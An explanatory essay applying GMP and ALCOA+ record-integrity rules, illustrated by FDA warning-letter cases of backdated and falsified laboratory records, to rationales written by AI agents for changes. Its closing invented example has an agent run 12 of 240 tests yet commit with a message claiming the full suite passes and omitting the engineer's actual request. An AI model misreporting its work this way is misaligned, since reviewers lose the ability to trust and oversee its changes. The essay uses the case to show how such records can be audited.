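# ALCOA+ data integrity principles applied to AI-written change rationales

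## What GMP asks of a record

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally enforced rules for making medicines. US texts call it CGMP, with a C for "current". Many of its rules cover what a factory or laboratory must write down, when, and in what form. Regulators use the acronym ALCOA for the qualities they look for in these records, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

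Regulators wrote the GMP record rules with batch sheets and laboratory notebooks in mind. AI systems now also make changes that need records, such as changes to code, written procedures or the pipeline that trains another model. Often the system that made the change also writes the change rationale, which explains what it changed, on what evidence and why. Anyone who relies on a rationale has to ask who made it, when, from what, and whether it is true, which are roughly the questions a drug inspector asks about a batch record. GMP rules don't bind software teams outside drug manufacture, but they are worth borrowing because drug regulators have decades of experience with records whose authors had reasons to tidy them up.

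### Why a record counts as evidence

A batch can pass its final test and still be defective. Many tests destroy the product, so the laboratory tests only a sample, and small samples miss rare faults. Suppose one vial in a thousand contains bacteria and the laboratory tests twenty. The chance that the sample includes at least one contaminated vial is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), which sets GMP for veterinary medicines, state that an end-product sterility test has limited power to detect contamination and that measurements taken during production are more informative, so manufacturers should not be able to rely on the end test alone.

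Finished vials carry little trace of whether the steriliser reached its temperature and for how long, or of who weighed the active ingredient and on which balance. An inspector who arrives eight months later can't observe these steps. Article 22 of the Regulation therefore requires a manufacturer's records to make the entire history of a batch traceable. The records must include the times at which production started, passed its critical stages and ended, the quantities the operators actually weighed, the identity of the operator at each significant step, and notes on anything unusual. The same records form the basis for deciding whether to release the batch.

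The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate their work, takes the same view of what records are for. Its *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) lists reasons for controlling records, the first being that they are evidence of activities performed. The list later mentions complaints, recalls and failed tests, where an investigator has to work out what went wrong from whatever people wrote at the time.

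Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as quoted in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a drug counts as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to CGMP. A firm that cannot show how it made a batch therefore has a legal problem even if every tablet in the batch is perfect.

### A memory aid and its spread

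ALCOA began as a memory aid for a nervous speaker. In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, Woollen (2010) recalls coining the acronym in the early 1990s, soon after he moved to FDA's Office of Enforcement following fifteen years as a field investigator. He had inherited the talks of Paul Lepore, an experienced speaker and a principal architect of the agency's good laboratory practice rules, who had taken early retirement. Woollen started making up acronyms to remember his material, and ALCOA stuck easily because everybody knew the aluminium company. When he ran out of room on a slide, he typed ALCOA as a bullet point, and at least one puzzled member of the audience asked him what it meant. He had to explain it so often that the quality-assurance profession adopted it.

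Woollen credits most of ALCOA's contents to existing FDA rules, especially one paragraph of the laboratory regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, 21 CFR 58.130(e). That paragraph already required people to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", to date each entry on the day they made it, and to sign or initial it. He calls accuracy an implied element. ALCOA is therefore a label for older duties and has no legal force of its own.

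By 2018 ALCOA had become official vocabulary. FDA's guidance that year used it to explain data integrity. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its own guidance and definitions in March 2018, and PIC/S adopted the MHRA's definition of data integrity in 2021. PIC/S also adopted the four additions that make up ALCOA+, citing European guidance on inspecting clinical trials. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021), which replaced its 2016 guidance, uses ALCOA+ as well. FDA kept the original five letters, but its definition of data integrity already includes completeness and consistency, which are two of the four additions.

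### The nine attributes

This table condenses the PIC/S definitions. The examples are illustrations, and several are based on cases or prohibitions in the PIC/S and WHO texts.

| Attribute | What it requires | A record that meets it | A record that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A reader can tell which person or computerised system did the task and when, and who altered the record, when and why | An analyst logs in under her own name and the software puts her ID on each run | Four analysts share one login |
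| Legible | The information is readable and unambiguous, including whatever a correction replaced | An operator strikes out a wrong weight with a single line, then initials and dates the correction | Correction fluid covers the old weight |
| Contemporaneous | People record actions, events and decisions as they take place | An operator writes down the mixer's stop time when the mixer stops | An operator fills in the whole shift's times from memory at six o'clock |
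| Original | The first capture of the information survives, in interactive form if it began that way | The laboratory keeps the data file that the instrument wrote | An analyst notes a weight on scrap paper, copies it to the worksheet and bins the scrap |
| Accurate | The record is a truthful representation of the facts | The worksheet shows the value that a calibrated balance displayed | The balance displayed 102.0 mg and the worksheet shows 100.2 mg |
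| Complete | Everything critical to recreating the event is there | The file holds the failed test, the investigation and the repeat test | The file holds only the repeat test, which passed |
| Consistent | Sequence, dates, units and rounding follow one defined scheme | Every laboratory on the site writes the month as a word | "03/04/26" means March in one laboratory and April in the next |
| Enduring | The record stays intact for as long as anyone may need it | Indelible ink in a bound notebook | A heat-sensitive printout that fades in two years |
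| Available | Reviewers can get at the record, in readable form, throughout that period | The archive produces the batch file during the inspection | The file exists, but the firm no longer has software that opens it |

The third row, contemporaneous, matters most for a change rationale, and the table understates it. Woollen says that the sooner someone writes down an observation, the better its quality. In WHO's example, an operator records the weight, date, time, name and balance number at the moment of weighing, not before or after. PIC/S extends the idea to decisions, calling for an accurate attestation of "what was decided and why, i.e. what influenced the decision at that time".

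That phrase is demanding because it refers to what actually led to the decision, which can differ from a convincing justification for it. A reason that somebody works out the following week doesn't qualify, however sound it is, and neither does a good argument written on the spot if it played no part in the decision.

For attribution, PIC/S accepts "the individual or computerised system" as the author of a recorded task, while FDA suggests asking whether activities are attributable to a specific individual. These positions rarely conflict when the system is an instrument such as a pH meter. WHO allows a scribe to record another person's work only exceptionally, where having the operator write would itself put the product or activity at risk, such as during work inside a sterile area. Following the MHRA's text, WHO expects the scribe to write while the operator works, the record to name both,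 and the operator to countersign wherever possible.

Woollen favors the original record because the first recording of data is generally the most accurate and reliable. This is hard to dispute for a balance reading, since each copy can introduce an error, but it is less obvious for an explanation, because people's first account of why they did something can be wrong.

Accuracy also differs from the other eight attributes because what makes a record accurate, or exposes it as inaccurate, mostly lies outside the record. An analyst can write a false weight in indelible ink, in the right notebook, at the right minute, over her own signature, and the record will appear to meet the other eight. PIC/S seems aware of this, since its entry for "accurate" is almost entirely about calibration, software validation, data review, the handling of deviations and staff training.

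In a WHO example, someone weighs a sample and forgets to date the worksheet, but the balance's printout and logbook both show the date. WHO still treats the omission as a possible lapse and wants the firm to find out why it happened. It rates the risk as low because a second source supplies the date and a reviewer can easily spot the gap. The omission would be more serious without the printout.

### Data, metadata, audit trails and true copies

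WHO uses "data" broadly to cover original records, true copies, and later transformations and reports of them, as long as people or instruments generate them at the time of the activity and a reader can fully reconstruct the activity from them.

Metadata are the facts that give a piece of data its meaning. FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without the unit "mg". Metadata also include the time stamp, the ID of the person who ran the test, the ID of the instrument and the audit trail. The audit trail is a computer-generated, time-stamped history of who created, altered or deleted a record.

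FDA illustrates the audit trail with high-performance liquid chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture and draws a curve with a peak for each component. The analyst can reprocess the curve afterwards. Moving the baseline changes the apparent size of a peak, and therefore the apparent amount of an impurity. The trail for such a run should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings used to measure the peaks and the details of any reprocessing, and the documentation should include a justification for the reprocessing. The software can record the user, the time and the settings automatically, but someone has to supply the justification. WHO describes the audit trail as covering the "who, what, when and why", and even in a well-built trail the "why" is usually someone's own account.

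A true copy is a copy that someone has verified to preserve the content and meaning of the original. WHO accepts either a dated signature or generation through a validated process as verification, and requires the copy to keep the information that describes context and structure. A PDF of a chromatogram reproduces the curve but may lose everything else, so PIC/S would prohibit PDF versions of electronic data wherever metadata could be lost. A document that falls short of a true copy can still circulate as a summary report, and most change rationales are summary reports in this sense. PIC/S accepts that such reports are commonly needed, but warns interested parties and inspectorates not to rely on them alone, because the supporting data are often absent and so cannot be reviewed.

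### Which texts bind

In the United States, the binding rules are in 21 CFR parts 210 to 212. FDA quotes sections 211.100 and 211.160 as requiring that certain activities be "documented at the time of performance", and a footnote in its guidance links the C in ALCOA (contemporaneous) to 211.100(b) and 211.160(a). Section 211.180 requires firms to keep original records, true copies or other accurate reproductions, and section 211.194 requires laboratory records to include complete data from all tests. Violations have led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees.

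The FDA guidance does not bind anyone, including FDA. It uses "should" for recommendations, and a firm may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. PIC/S describes its guide as "not mandatory or enforceable under law" and directs inspectors to base any deficiency on national legislation or on the PIC/S guides to GMP and distribution practice. WHO offers information, guidance and recommendations, and the MHRA's 2018 document is also guidance.

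The PIC/S sentence is the clearest demand that a record capture the reasons for a decision as they stood at the time, but it is only advisory. The US requirement to document at the time of performance is law, but it applies to activities rather than the reasons for them. An inspector who objects to a reason supplied late therefore has to find a regulation that supports the objection.

### The European position

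Chapter 4 of the European Union's GMP guide for human medicines covers documentation. The guide is volume 4 of EudraLex, the Commission's collection of pharmaceutical rules. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that the EU and PIC/S jointly published a draft revision of the chapter on 7 July 2025, with a revised annex on computerised systems and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Comments were due by 7 October 2025. The draft uses ALCOA++, which extends ALCOA+ with a tenth attribute, "traceable". The draft's glossary also defines true copy, certified copy and verified copy, according to a trade article, *EMA: Chapter 4 - new Requirements for GMP Documentation?*.

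The page for the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists the consultation as closed. That doesn't show whether the Commission has adopted the chapter, or with what wording, so anyone citing it as a current requirement needs to check Volume 4 first.

The draft's definitions of the ALCOA terms are not legally binding, although some industry commentary has called them the first "legally binding definitions". A consultation draft has no binding force, and this one would amend a text that the Commission's own title calls guidelines. If adopted, the definitions would carry considerable weight with inspectors, but they would not become articles of a regulation.

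Europe now has directly applicable GMP law for veterinary medicines, Regulation 2025/2091, which has applied since 16 July 2026. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq describes the main change as the replacement of "should", used in the earlier guidance, with "shall". Paris (2026), in *Veterinary GMP 2026*, finds the substance still aligned with the general EU guide. Article 2 defines thirty terms, from "pharmaceutical quality system" to "signed", but no ALCOA attributes, although the regulation would be a natural place for binding definitions of them in European GMP.

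Much of the content is there all the same, without the acronym:

- Article 22(2) covers timing: "Records shall be made or completed at the time each action is taken".
- Article 25 requires manufacturers to protect data against loss and tampering from the moment the data come into being, and to ensure the accuracy, completeness, availability and legibility of documents until the retention period ends.
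- Anyone who alters an entry must sign and date the alteration and leave the original information readable, with the reason "where appropriate".
- Annex IV, on computerised systems, requires a record of which operator created, changed, confirmed or deleted data, with the date and time.

Under Annex IV, a manufacturer decides from a risk assessment whether to build an audit trail into a system. Regardless of that assessment, the manufacturer must document a reason whenever someone changes or deletes relevant data.

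### The change-control record

Everything so far concerns records of work that follows an existing procedure. When a firm wants to alter the procedure, the equipment or the software, it uses change control, and the change-control record is the closest GMP relative of a change rationale. The European Commission's veterinary Regulation spreads the relevant duties over several articles. A file that proved a firm had met them would contain roughly this:

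- a description of the change, with the old and new versions of each document it touches;
- an evaluation of its likely effect on the quality of the finished product and on consistent production;
- a finding on whether the change departs from the product's marketing authorisation and, where the law requires it, the authority's approval;
- the signatures of authorised persons, with dates, and the date on which the new version takes effect;
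- validation results, if the change is significant enough to need them;
- an evaluation of the change after the firm has put it into practice.

It matters that the justification comes early in that list, with the evaluation. Article 5 calls for planned changes to be evaluated prospectively and approved before implementation, and under Article 26 the manufacturer considers the effects on the product before making any change to the process. The justification is therefore written while the change is still a proposal that someone can refuse. In many firms that decision belongs to the quality unit, which has authority to approve or reject procedures, records and products. The reason given for a corrected worksheet entry, by contrast, accompanies the correction and explains something already done.

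Four terms describe the equivalent material in AI work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor or test runner. A diff is the exact difference between a file before and after a change. The execution log is the record of the agent's inputs, tool calls and results, kept by the surrounding software rather than the model. The reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working towards an action or answer.

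A diff provides the first item of a change-control record, the description of the change, with almost no help, and does so more exactly than most people would. A reviewer relies largely on the agent's own text for the justification. If the agent wrote its rationale after editing the file, nobody had the chance to weigh the reasons before the change was made.

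## How regulators detect and punish backdated and reconstructed records

Records are sometimes late for ordinary reasons, such as a busy operator or a logbook in another room. GMP has ways of handling late records, and regulators reserve severe treatment for people who pass them off as prompt. Backdating means giving a record a date earlier than the day it was made. Reconstruction means producing a record after the event, from memory or surviving evidence. It becomes falsification when the author lets readers believe the record dates from the event itself.

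Much of the public evidence comes from FDA warning letters. At the end of an inspection, investigators can give the firm a list of observations on Form 483. If the firm's reply doesn't satisfy FDA, the agency may send a warning letter, which it publishes. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 303 letters about drugs and biologics in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 190 the year before. Inspections led to 135 of them, and most of the others concerned websites, labels or advertising. The letters cover only those FDA caught, so they can't be used to calculate how common backdating is.

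### Comparing the written time with other traces

A date on a worksheet is only the writer's claim, so an inspector checks it against evidence that the writer did not produce and could not easily change.

An analyst at an Indian manufacturer attached printouts to a worksheet, signed it and dated it 29 July 2011. A colleague reviewed the worksheet and signed with the same date. But quality assurance did not issue the blank worksheet until 31 July, so both dates were impossible. During the inspection the analyst acknowledged that he had backdated the sheet on 31 July, and FDA cited the episode in its letter to the firm. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, notes that FDA could prove the backdating only because the false date fell before the form's release. If quality assurance had issued the form on 28 July, the signed and reviewed worksheet would have looked valid.

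The trap worked because the firm kept track of its blank forms. FDA suggests issuing blanks in numbered sets and accounting for every form afterwards. It also favors bound notebooks with numbered pages, because a missing page leaves a visible gap.

Computer systems give investigators more records to compare. An instrument's data file has its own timestamp, and an audit trail can also record attempts to log in or to rename or delete a file. If a worksheet dates a test to Monday but the instrument created the file on Wednesday, the worksheet has the wrong date or describes a different test. FDA also routinely asks for records not kept for GMP purposes, such as shipping records, because they can help reconstruct an activity. Door logs and attendance sheets are useful for the same reason. If an operator signs for a reading at 2 a.m. but the door log shows that she left at 11 p.m., either someone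 else took the reading or nobody did.

Physical materials are harder to falsify than paper. A reader of the MHRA Inspectorate's *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a blog post by the UK regulator's inspectors, asked how to detect a test that has complete records but never took place. David Churchward replied for the inspectorate, recommending checks of the raw data, including audit trails, and reconciliation of materials. A real test uses up sample, reagents and culture plates, so if a test was invented, more of these remain than the records imply.

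FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), a warning letter to a contract testing laboratory in Hyderabad, describes a mismatch of this kind that the laboratory's own staff had found. According to the logbook, someone had put a set of sample plates in an incubator, but the auditors could not find them there.

A product's test results sometimes contradict its records. FDA's *Tyche Industries Ltd* (2025), a warning letter to an Indian maker of active ingredients, describes a batch for which operators recorded drying-oven temperatures while the oven was off. The batch later failed its limit for residual solvents, as one would expect of material that had not been through a working dryer. A member of management told investigators that two operators had admitted inventing the temperatures. Three managers, including the one in charge of quality control, also admitted helping to prepare a "backdated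 calculation sheet" that the investigator received as evidence. FDA placed the firm's products on import alert in January 2025, a month before it sent the letter.

Inspectors try to work from raw data because summaries hide most traces of backdating and reconstruction. The MHRA Inspectorate adds that someone always has to prepare a report and can influence which data go into it.

Detecting a backdated record depends on evidence that its writer cannot alter. FDA's *Huons Co., Ltd* (2026), a warning letter to a South Korean maker of injectable drugs, describes a microbiology team leader who manipulated camera timestamps to create backdated documentation. Timestamped photographs are normally good independent evidence, but here the person with a motive to change the times could change them. For much the same reason, FDA recommends giving administrator rights over a computer system to people who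 are not responsible for the content of its records.

### Entries that are too early or too regular

Investigators can spot some suspect records without comparing them with anything else. In August 2025, investigators at Tentamus found five blank preventive-maintenance forms already signed under "Performed by" and dated 9 January 2025. A signature is supposed to confirm what a form records, but anyone could have filled in these forms months later and had a signed January record of the work.

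*FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that investigators at Wizcure Pharmaa, an Indian drugmaker, found laboratory forms pre-filled with microbiological results, including those of sterility tests. A sterility result depends on what grows during incubation, so nobody can know it in advance.

Excessive regularity is a weaker sign. Suppose a packaging procedure calls for a check every 60 minutes and the log shows eight consecutive checks exactly on the hour. Operators get interrupted, and if each check were equally likely to fall on any of the eleven minutes from five before the hour to five after, the chance of eight exact hits would be (1/11)⁸, or about one in 214 million. The operator almost certainly didn't write down the true minute every time. But she may have rounded, which is sloppy but not fraudulent, so the pattern only gives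 an inspector a reason to pull the equipment's own data.

The procedure may also be at fault. The MHRA Inspectorate warns that when a procedure sets an exact interval, staff may be tempted to backdate a check they were too busy to make on time, especially if they fear discipline for missing it. It suggests writing "every 60 ±5 minutes" instead. The same post describes firms that keep a single packaging record for two areas. Staff in the area without the record have to rely on memory or scraps of paper, and splitting the record in two solves the problem.

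### Watching people work

Investigators also catch backdating by seeing it happen. On 14 August 2025, the first day of the Tentamus inspection, they watched the laboratory manager sign records reconciling spectrometry analyses and backdate them to 6 March, more than five months earlier. FDA noted that it had cited the firm for late recording in several earlier inspections. The laboratory suspended the supervisor and promised staff retraining and a third-party review of its backdating. FDA found the reply inadequate because it did not establish how far the problem extended or why it kept recurring.

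FDA's *Chemspec Chemicals Private Limited* (2025), a warning letter to a maker of active ingredients in Navi Mumbai, describes the clearest case of reconstruction. Investigators found production staff in an office filling in batch records, entering weights, measures and temperatures for earlier operations that they had neither performed nor seen. FDA does not explain where the figures came from. The staff may have copied correct values from someone's notes, or they may have entered whatever the procedure called for. Someone reading the finished record could not tell which, and would take it for a first-hand account.

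Chemspec's quality unit did not investigate the practice until the inspectors pointed it out. FDA had raised similar problems with the firm in a February 2025 letter, and it concluded from the repetition that executive management had inadequate control over manufacturing.

According to Al-Faruque, the investigators at Wizcure saw microbial growth on culture plates in an incubator, but the next day plates with the same identification had none. Management and a microbiologist confirmed that someone had thrown away the original plates and substituted new ones. The investigators then closely tracked fresh environmental samples, and several showed contamination in the area where the firm filled sterile products. Wizcure told FDA that it had suspended manufacturing and hired a consultant.

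Inspectors can observe closely only for the week or so that an inspection lasts, and staff know that it is happening. Even so, people falsified records surprisingly often.

### Looking for discarded originals

Someone who replaces a true record usually has to get rid of the original. At the start of the Tentamus inspection, an investigator saw staff trying to remove two large garbage bags containing torn chromatographic results and spreadsheets, with handwritten notes on them, from the validation of a test method. The official file for that validation contained only handwritten values. FDA also found that staff recorded procedures, results and method changes in personal diaries, which the firm had no way of controlling or keeping.

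Missing records can therefore make a file look suspicious. If handwritten values have no instrument printout, the original is missing and somebody has to explain why. Chemspec's quality assurance manager told investigators that the firm did not keep original pages when it replaced them. The firm also ran two logbooks for issuing lot numbers, and comparing them showed that it had issued two batch records for the same lots.

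Discarding documents can breach data integrity rules even when nobody intends to deceive. Quality control staff at Genzyme Ireland used unofficial checklists to review laboratory records, then threw the checklists away. Al-Faruque quotes FDA's view that this left the laboratory records incomplete. The checklists would have shown what the reviewers queried, and without them the records show only that a review took place.

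The Huons case involved several forms of concealment. FDA inspected the firm's Jecheon plant, which makes drugs in ampoules, in November 2025. Investigators asked for the worksheets from studies of a mixing tank and its transfer line, which included tests for live bacteria and for endotoxin, a toxic residue of bacteria. The firm produced only some of them. The next day, management disclosed serious breaches of data integrity. One run had failed its endotoxin limit, and nobody had documented or investigated the failure. Another run had shown significant bacterial growth, and the team leader had told staff to throw away the plates.

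The team leader also admitted cutting completed pages out of a logbook with a knife. The pages were replaced with new ones made to look like the originals, and the team leader instructed an analyst to backdate the new pages and leave out information about bacterial samples. FDA separately found 1,897 blank, uncontrolled forms in the microbiology laboratories. When blank forms are not numbered or counted, anyone can write a replacement page without leaving a gap in the sequence.

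A request for raw worksheets and an incomplete answer finally exposed the fraud. FDA's account does not show whether the investigators would have spotted the new logbook pages on their own. The same doubt applies to Tyche, where the evidence FDA reports is a series of admissions.

### Explanations that came after the result

A reconstructed reason is harder to describe than a false time or a missing page, because it need not contain a lie. Huons is an example that has little to do with dates.

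A batch there failed its first test because of unknown impurities. The firm suspected contaminated glassware, which would have meant the drug was fine and the test was wrong. The laboratory tried to recreate the suspected conditions by preparing a second sample in glassware marked for disposal. If dirty glassware had caused the impurities, this sample should have failed too, but it passed. The firm nevertheless used the passing result to justify throwing out the original failure.

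The firm proposed a reasonable explanation and ran a sensible experiment to test it, but kept the explanation even though the result counted against it. FDA cited this as a failure to investigate and asked for an independent review of every failing result the firm had invalidated over three years, with the results sorted by whether the evidence for a laboratory error was conclusive.

Tentamus had no investigation or other document to explain a similar reversal. In September 2023 it reported that a sample contained too many microbes to count. It then issued revised reports, on 30 September and 3 November, in which the same sample, with the same test date, passed. The laboratory later told FDA that the customer had asked it not to investigate because the test was "for informational purposes only". FDA replied that an agreement with a customer does not override a laboratory's duties under GMP.

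Firms may lawfully set aside a bad result, but FDA requires a documented, scientifically sound justification. The original result must stay in the batch record with the investigation report that discredits it, so the quality unit can judge the justification against the result.

### Why the drug counts as adulterated

Under US law, a drug can count as adulterated because of how a firm made it, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The purpose of CGMP under the statute is to assure that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity its maker claims, and a firm can fail to provide that assurance even when the drug has all four.

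Section 211.160(a) of the regulations requires laboratories to document their control work as they do it. The manager at Tentamus signed in August but dated the signatures March, so the laboratory's controls did not conform to CGMP and the drugs it tested were adulterated. FDA did not have to find a defective tablet. Tentamus doesn't make drugs, but FDA treats a contractor as an extension of the manufacturer's own facility. The laboratory's failures therefore counted against its clients' products, and the agency warned that it might refuse those products entry to the United States.

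Tentamus argued that the torn validation papers did not concern drugs meant for the US market. FDA replied that the laboratory used the same procedures, equipment and practices for everything it tested. FDA also had a separate ground for calling the drugs adulterated, because the Act treats drugs as adulterated if the firm delays or limits an inspection. Besides the garbage bags, the firm had denied using certain audit forms, eight of which were then found in a manager's office. The manager said that senior management had told him not to share audit details with the investigator.

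In its letters to Chemspec and Tyche, FDA relied on the statute itself rather than the part 211 regulations, because those regulations cover finished drugs and the two firms make active ingredients. It interpreted CGMP using Q7, an international guideline for such ingredients. In *New Guidance Refines FDA's Thinking on Data Integrity* (2018), the law firm Alston & Bird observed that FDA had added wording about its statutory authority to the final version of its data integrity guidance. The firm interpreted this to mean that FDA wanted its enforcement power to rest on the statute, since guidance could not support it.

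A violation does not require intent to deceive. FDA requires a full investigation of suspected falsification or alteration "regardless of intent". Alston & Bird interprets this to mean that honest mistakes are also data integrity lapses and must go through the same quality system.

A firm with good tablets and a few pre-signed maintenance forms can receive the same legal label as a firm that destroyed evidence of bacteria. FDA varies its response, from a letter to an import alert to pressing for a recall. The shared label can look harsh, but it is hard to avoid if records are to be reliable evidence. If FDA had to prove that the product was bad, it would have to rely on end-product tests, which miss rare faults, or on the firm's own records, which are in dispute.

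### Why one false record damages the others

Huons defended its sterile operations with years of environmental and sterility data, which it said showed a low risk. FDA rejected this argument because the falsification in the laboratory cast doubt on all of the firm's microbiological data. For the same reason, FDA rejected the monitoring data Huons cited to defend its glove cleaning. Huons conceded that it might be "premature to draw conclusions" from three years of sterility results.

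Falsifying a small share of test records can destroy most of their value. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 samples are contaminated, and an honest laboratory's test catches 99% of those while passing every clean sample. About 99.98% of the passing records are then correct. Now suppose staff turn four out of five failures into passes. About 16 contaminated samples get passing records, and the share of passing records that are correct drops to 98.4%. Since 98% of all the samples were clean to begin with, a reader learns almost nothing from a passing record.

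The four-out-of-five figure is an assumption, and in a real case nobody knows the figure when the first false record is found. Reading the logbook more carefully at Huons would not have revealed it, because the replacement pages were designed to resemble real ones. The people involved may also have had access to other records. Huons later disclosed recurring integrity problems in a different laboratory, which tested for organic carbon. Honest analysts at such a firm lose credit for work they did properly, but they can regain it when someone independent shows which records the falsifiers could not have tampered with.

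That is roughly what FDA's remediation demands are for. The letters share a good deal of wording. The fullest versions, those to Huons and Tentamus, ask for:

- an investigation with a written protocol that covers every laboratory and system, or justifies leaving one out;
- interviews with current and former employees, preferably by a qualified third party;
- an account of every kind of lapse, including omissions, deletions, destroyed records and entries that staff did not make at the time;
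- an assessment of the risk to patients from drugs already on the market and from continuing operations;
- the root causes, and whether the people responsible can still influence the firm's data;
- interim protection, such as telling customers or running more tests;
- audits by a consultant every year for at least two years.

FDA also wanted Tentamus to provide a list of all method validations since 2022, a third party's assessment of them, and copies of the letters telling clients which validations needed revision. It wanted Huons to have an outsider present in the microbiology laboratory, and to photograph all results under electronic controls that prevent anyone from manipulating them.

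Firms tend to offer less than this. Tyche removed some of the employees involved and planned to hire a consultant, with an action plan due about ten months after the inspection. FDA objected that Tyche had not determined the extent of the falsification or explained how it would prevent the other participants from repeating it. Chemspec reported that it had recovered only about half of its original batch records. Huons commissioned an outside assessment and promised FDA the reports, then reclassified the work as an "internal audit" and withheld them. FDA rejected the new label because the assessment was part of an investigation that the inspection had triggered.

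On 24 March 2026, FDA recommended that Huons recall every unexpired batch from the site that was in distribution and intended for the US market. The firm agreed the next day, and it also committed to suspend production for the United States.

Dismissing people who falsify records is a poor substitute for finding out why they did it. In the same reply for the MHRA Inspectorate, Churchward suggested asking what incentive the person had to falsify the record, why it seemed acceptable, and how the opportunity arose. A firm that asks only whether the person was honest will miss causes such as a check interval that staff can't meet or a logbook kept in the wrong room.

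### The late entry and the open correction

The lawful way to deal with a missed record is a late entry, which is an entry made after the event and openly marked as such, with its real date, author and reason. An invented case shows how one works. An operator reads a cold-room thermometer on Monday afternoon and realises on Tuesday morning that she never wrote the reading down. She leaves Monday's space empty and uses the next free line, so that the order of the entries stays true. Her entry might contain:

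- the words "late entry" and the actual time of writing, 08:15 on Tuesday 9 June 2026;
- the event it concerns, a temperature check at about 16:00 on Monday 8 June;
- what she remembers, a reading of about 4.5 °C;
- what other evidence shows, a chart-recorder value of 4.6 °C at 16:00, with a copy of the chart attached;
- why it is late, namely that the logbook was in the other building;
- her own signature, and later that of a reviewer, with the date of the review.

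She could instead have written "4.6 °C, Monday, 16:00" in the empty space and initialled it. The temperature would be right, and she did perform the check. The entry would still be false, because it would pass off a figure taken from a chart on Tuesday as a reading she had written down on Monday. A late entry differs from fraud in that it discloses when the author made the record and what the author made it from, so a reader can decide how far to trust it.

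Disclosing that an entry is late doesn't make it contemporaneous. The operator still missed the requirement to record the check at the time, and the firm should ask why, as WHO would about a forgotten date on a worksheet. If no chart or printout supports the entry, the operator has to state in it that it rests on memory, and it will carry less weight. The Chemspec staff who had not seen the earlier operations could not have written an honest late entry about them as witnesses. At most they could have listed what other documents showed about the work, under their own names and the date they wrote the entry.

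When someone corrects a paper record, the struck-out value should stay readable, with the reason for the change, initials and date beside it. In a computer system, the audit trail has to preserve the old value, and FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to looking over the cross-outs on a paper record. The MHRA Inspectorate warns that some software includes annotation tools that change how a report looks without leaving a visible trail. It calls these tools "electronic correction fluid" and would not permit them.

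The MHRA Inspectorate allows a firm to re-create a record in exceptional cases, where the original is too damaged to use or contains an error that can't be properly corrected. The firm either makes a verified true copy or rewrites the record and keeps the original as evidence. Both require justification and approval through the quality system, with oversight by quality assurance. FDA likewise expects firms to keep incomplete or erroneous forms in the permanent record, along with a written justification for replacing them.

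Chemspec had also replaced pages, which is not forbidden in itself. But it classed the replacements as administrative corrections, had no procedure for investigating them and threw the originals away. Because it could not show FDA what had been on the old pages, it could not defend even a replacement made for an innocent reason.

Reviewers can unintentionally push people towards backdating. *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review*, a trade news item about a Chinese maker of active ingredients, describes batch records with blank fields and sticky notes from quality assurance telling operators to enter the missing data. Reviewers are right to flag gaps, but if the operator fills the box without dating the entry and the note is removed, the page looks as though it had always been complete. The reviewer could instead ask for a dated late entry, though the page would be less tidy.

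A reason recorded late is harder to support than a reading recorded late. The operator in the hypothetical case had a chart recorder to back up her memory of the temperature. If she had waited until Tuesday to explain why she had turned the cooling up, the chart could confirm that the temperature fell and when, but her own account would be the only evidence of the reason.

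## Deciding which record of an AI-made change is the original, and who made it

Staff at a drug laboratory usually know where the original record is, either in a bound notebook or in an instrument's data file. An AI-made change leaves records in several places, and people mostly read the last ones created.

In an invented example, a company is preparing to train a language model. A filter gives each pair of documents in the training data a similarity score between 0 and 1, and deletes one of the two if the score is above a threshold. An engineer tells an agent to shorten the training run. At 14:02 the agent lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, so the filter will delete more documents and leave less to train on. At 14:04 the agent runs 12 of the project's 240 tests, and all 12 pass. At 14:06 it commits the change, saving the new version to the project's history with the message "improves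 duplicate removal; full test suite passes". The agent makes two more commits that afternoon, and at 17:30 a merge tool squashes all three, replacing them with a single commit.

The message doesn't mention the shorter run the engineer asked for, and twelve tests are not the full suite. Someone who has only the message can't discover either problem, so the first step is to find out which other records survive.

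### What the change leaves behind

The table covers the invented example. The lifetimes are typical, and a company can change most of them.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Who can alter it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The engineer, plus whoever wrote the agent's standing instructions | Anyone who can edit the saved session | As long as the saved session, often weeks |
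| Execution log | The software around the model | The machine's administrator, and the agent itself if it can write to the log's folder | Days to months |
| Reasoning trace | The model | The provider, which may shorten or withhold it, and anyone who can edit the saved session | Often no longer than the session |
| Diff | Version-control software, which calculates it from two saved versions of the file | Anyone with permission to rewrite the project's history | As long as the project |
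| Test output | The test runner, though the agent chooses which tests to run and how much output to save | Anyone who can edit the log | As long as the log, or minutes if nobody saves it |
| Commit message | The agent | The agent or the engineer before the merge, and afterwards anyone who can rewrite history | As long as the project, unless a squash replaces it |
| Pull-request description, the text that asks colleagues to accept the change | The agent or the engineer | Its author, and usually the project's maintainers, at any time | As long as the project stays with the same hosting service |

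Apart from the diff, the records that last longest are the ones written longest after the event. The agent wrote the commit message two minutes after the tests, and somebody may write the pull-request description hours later. Both can still exist after the log that shows which tests ran is gone.

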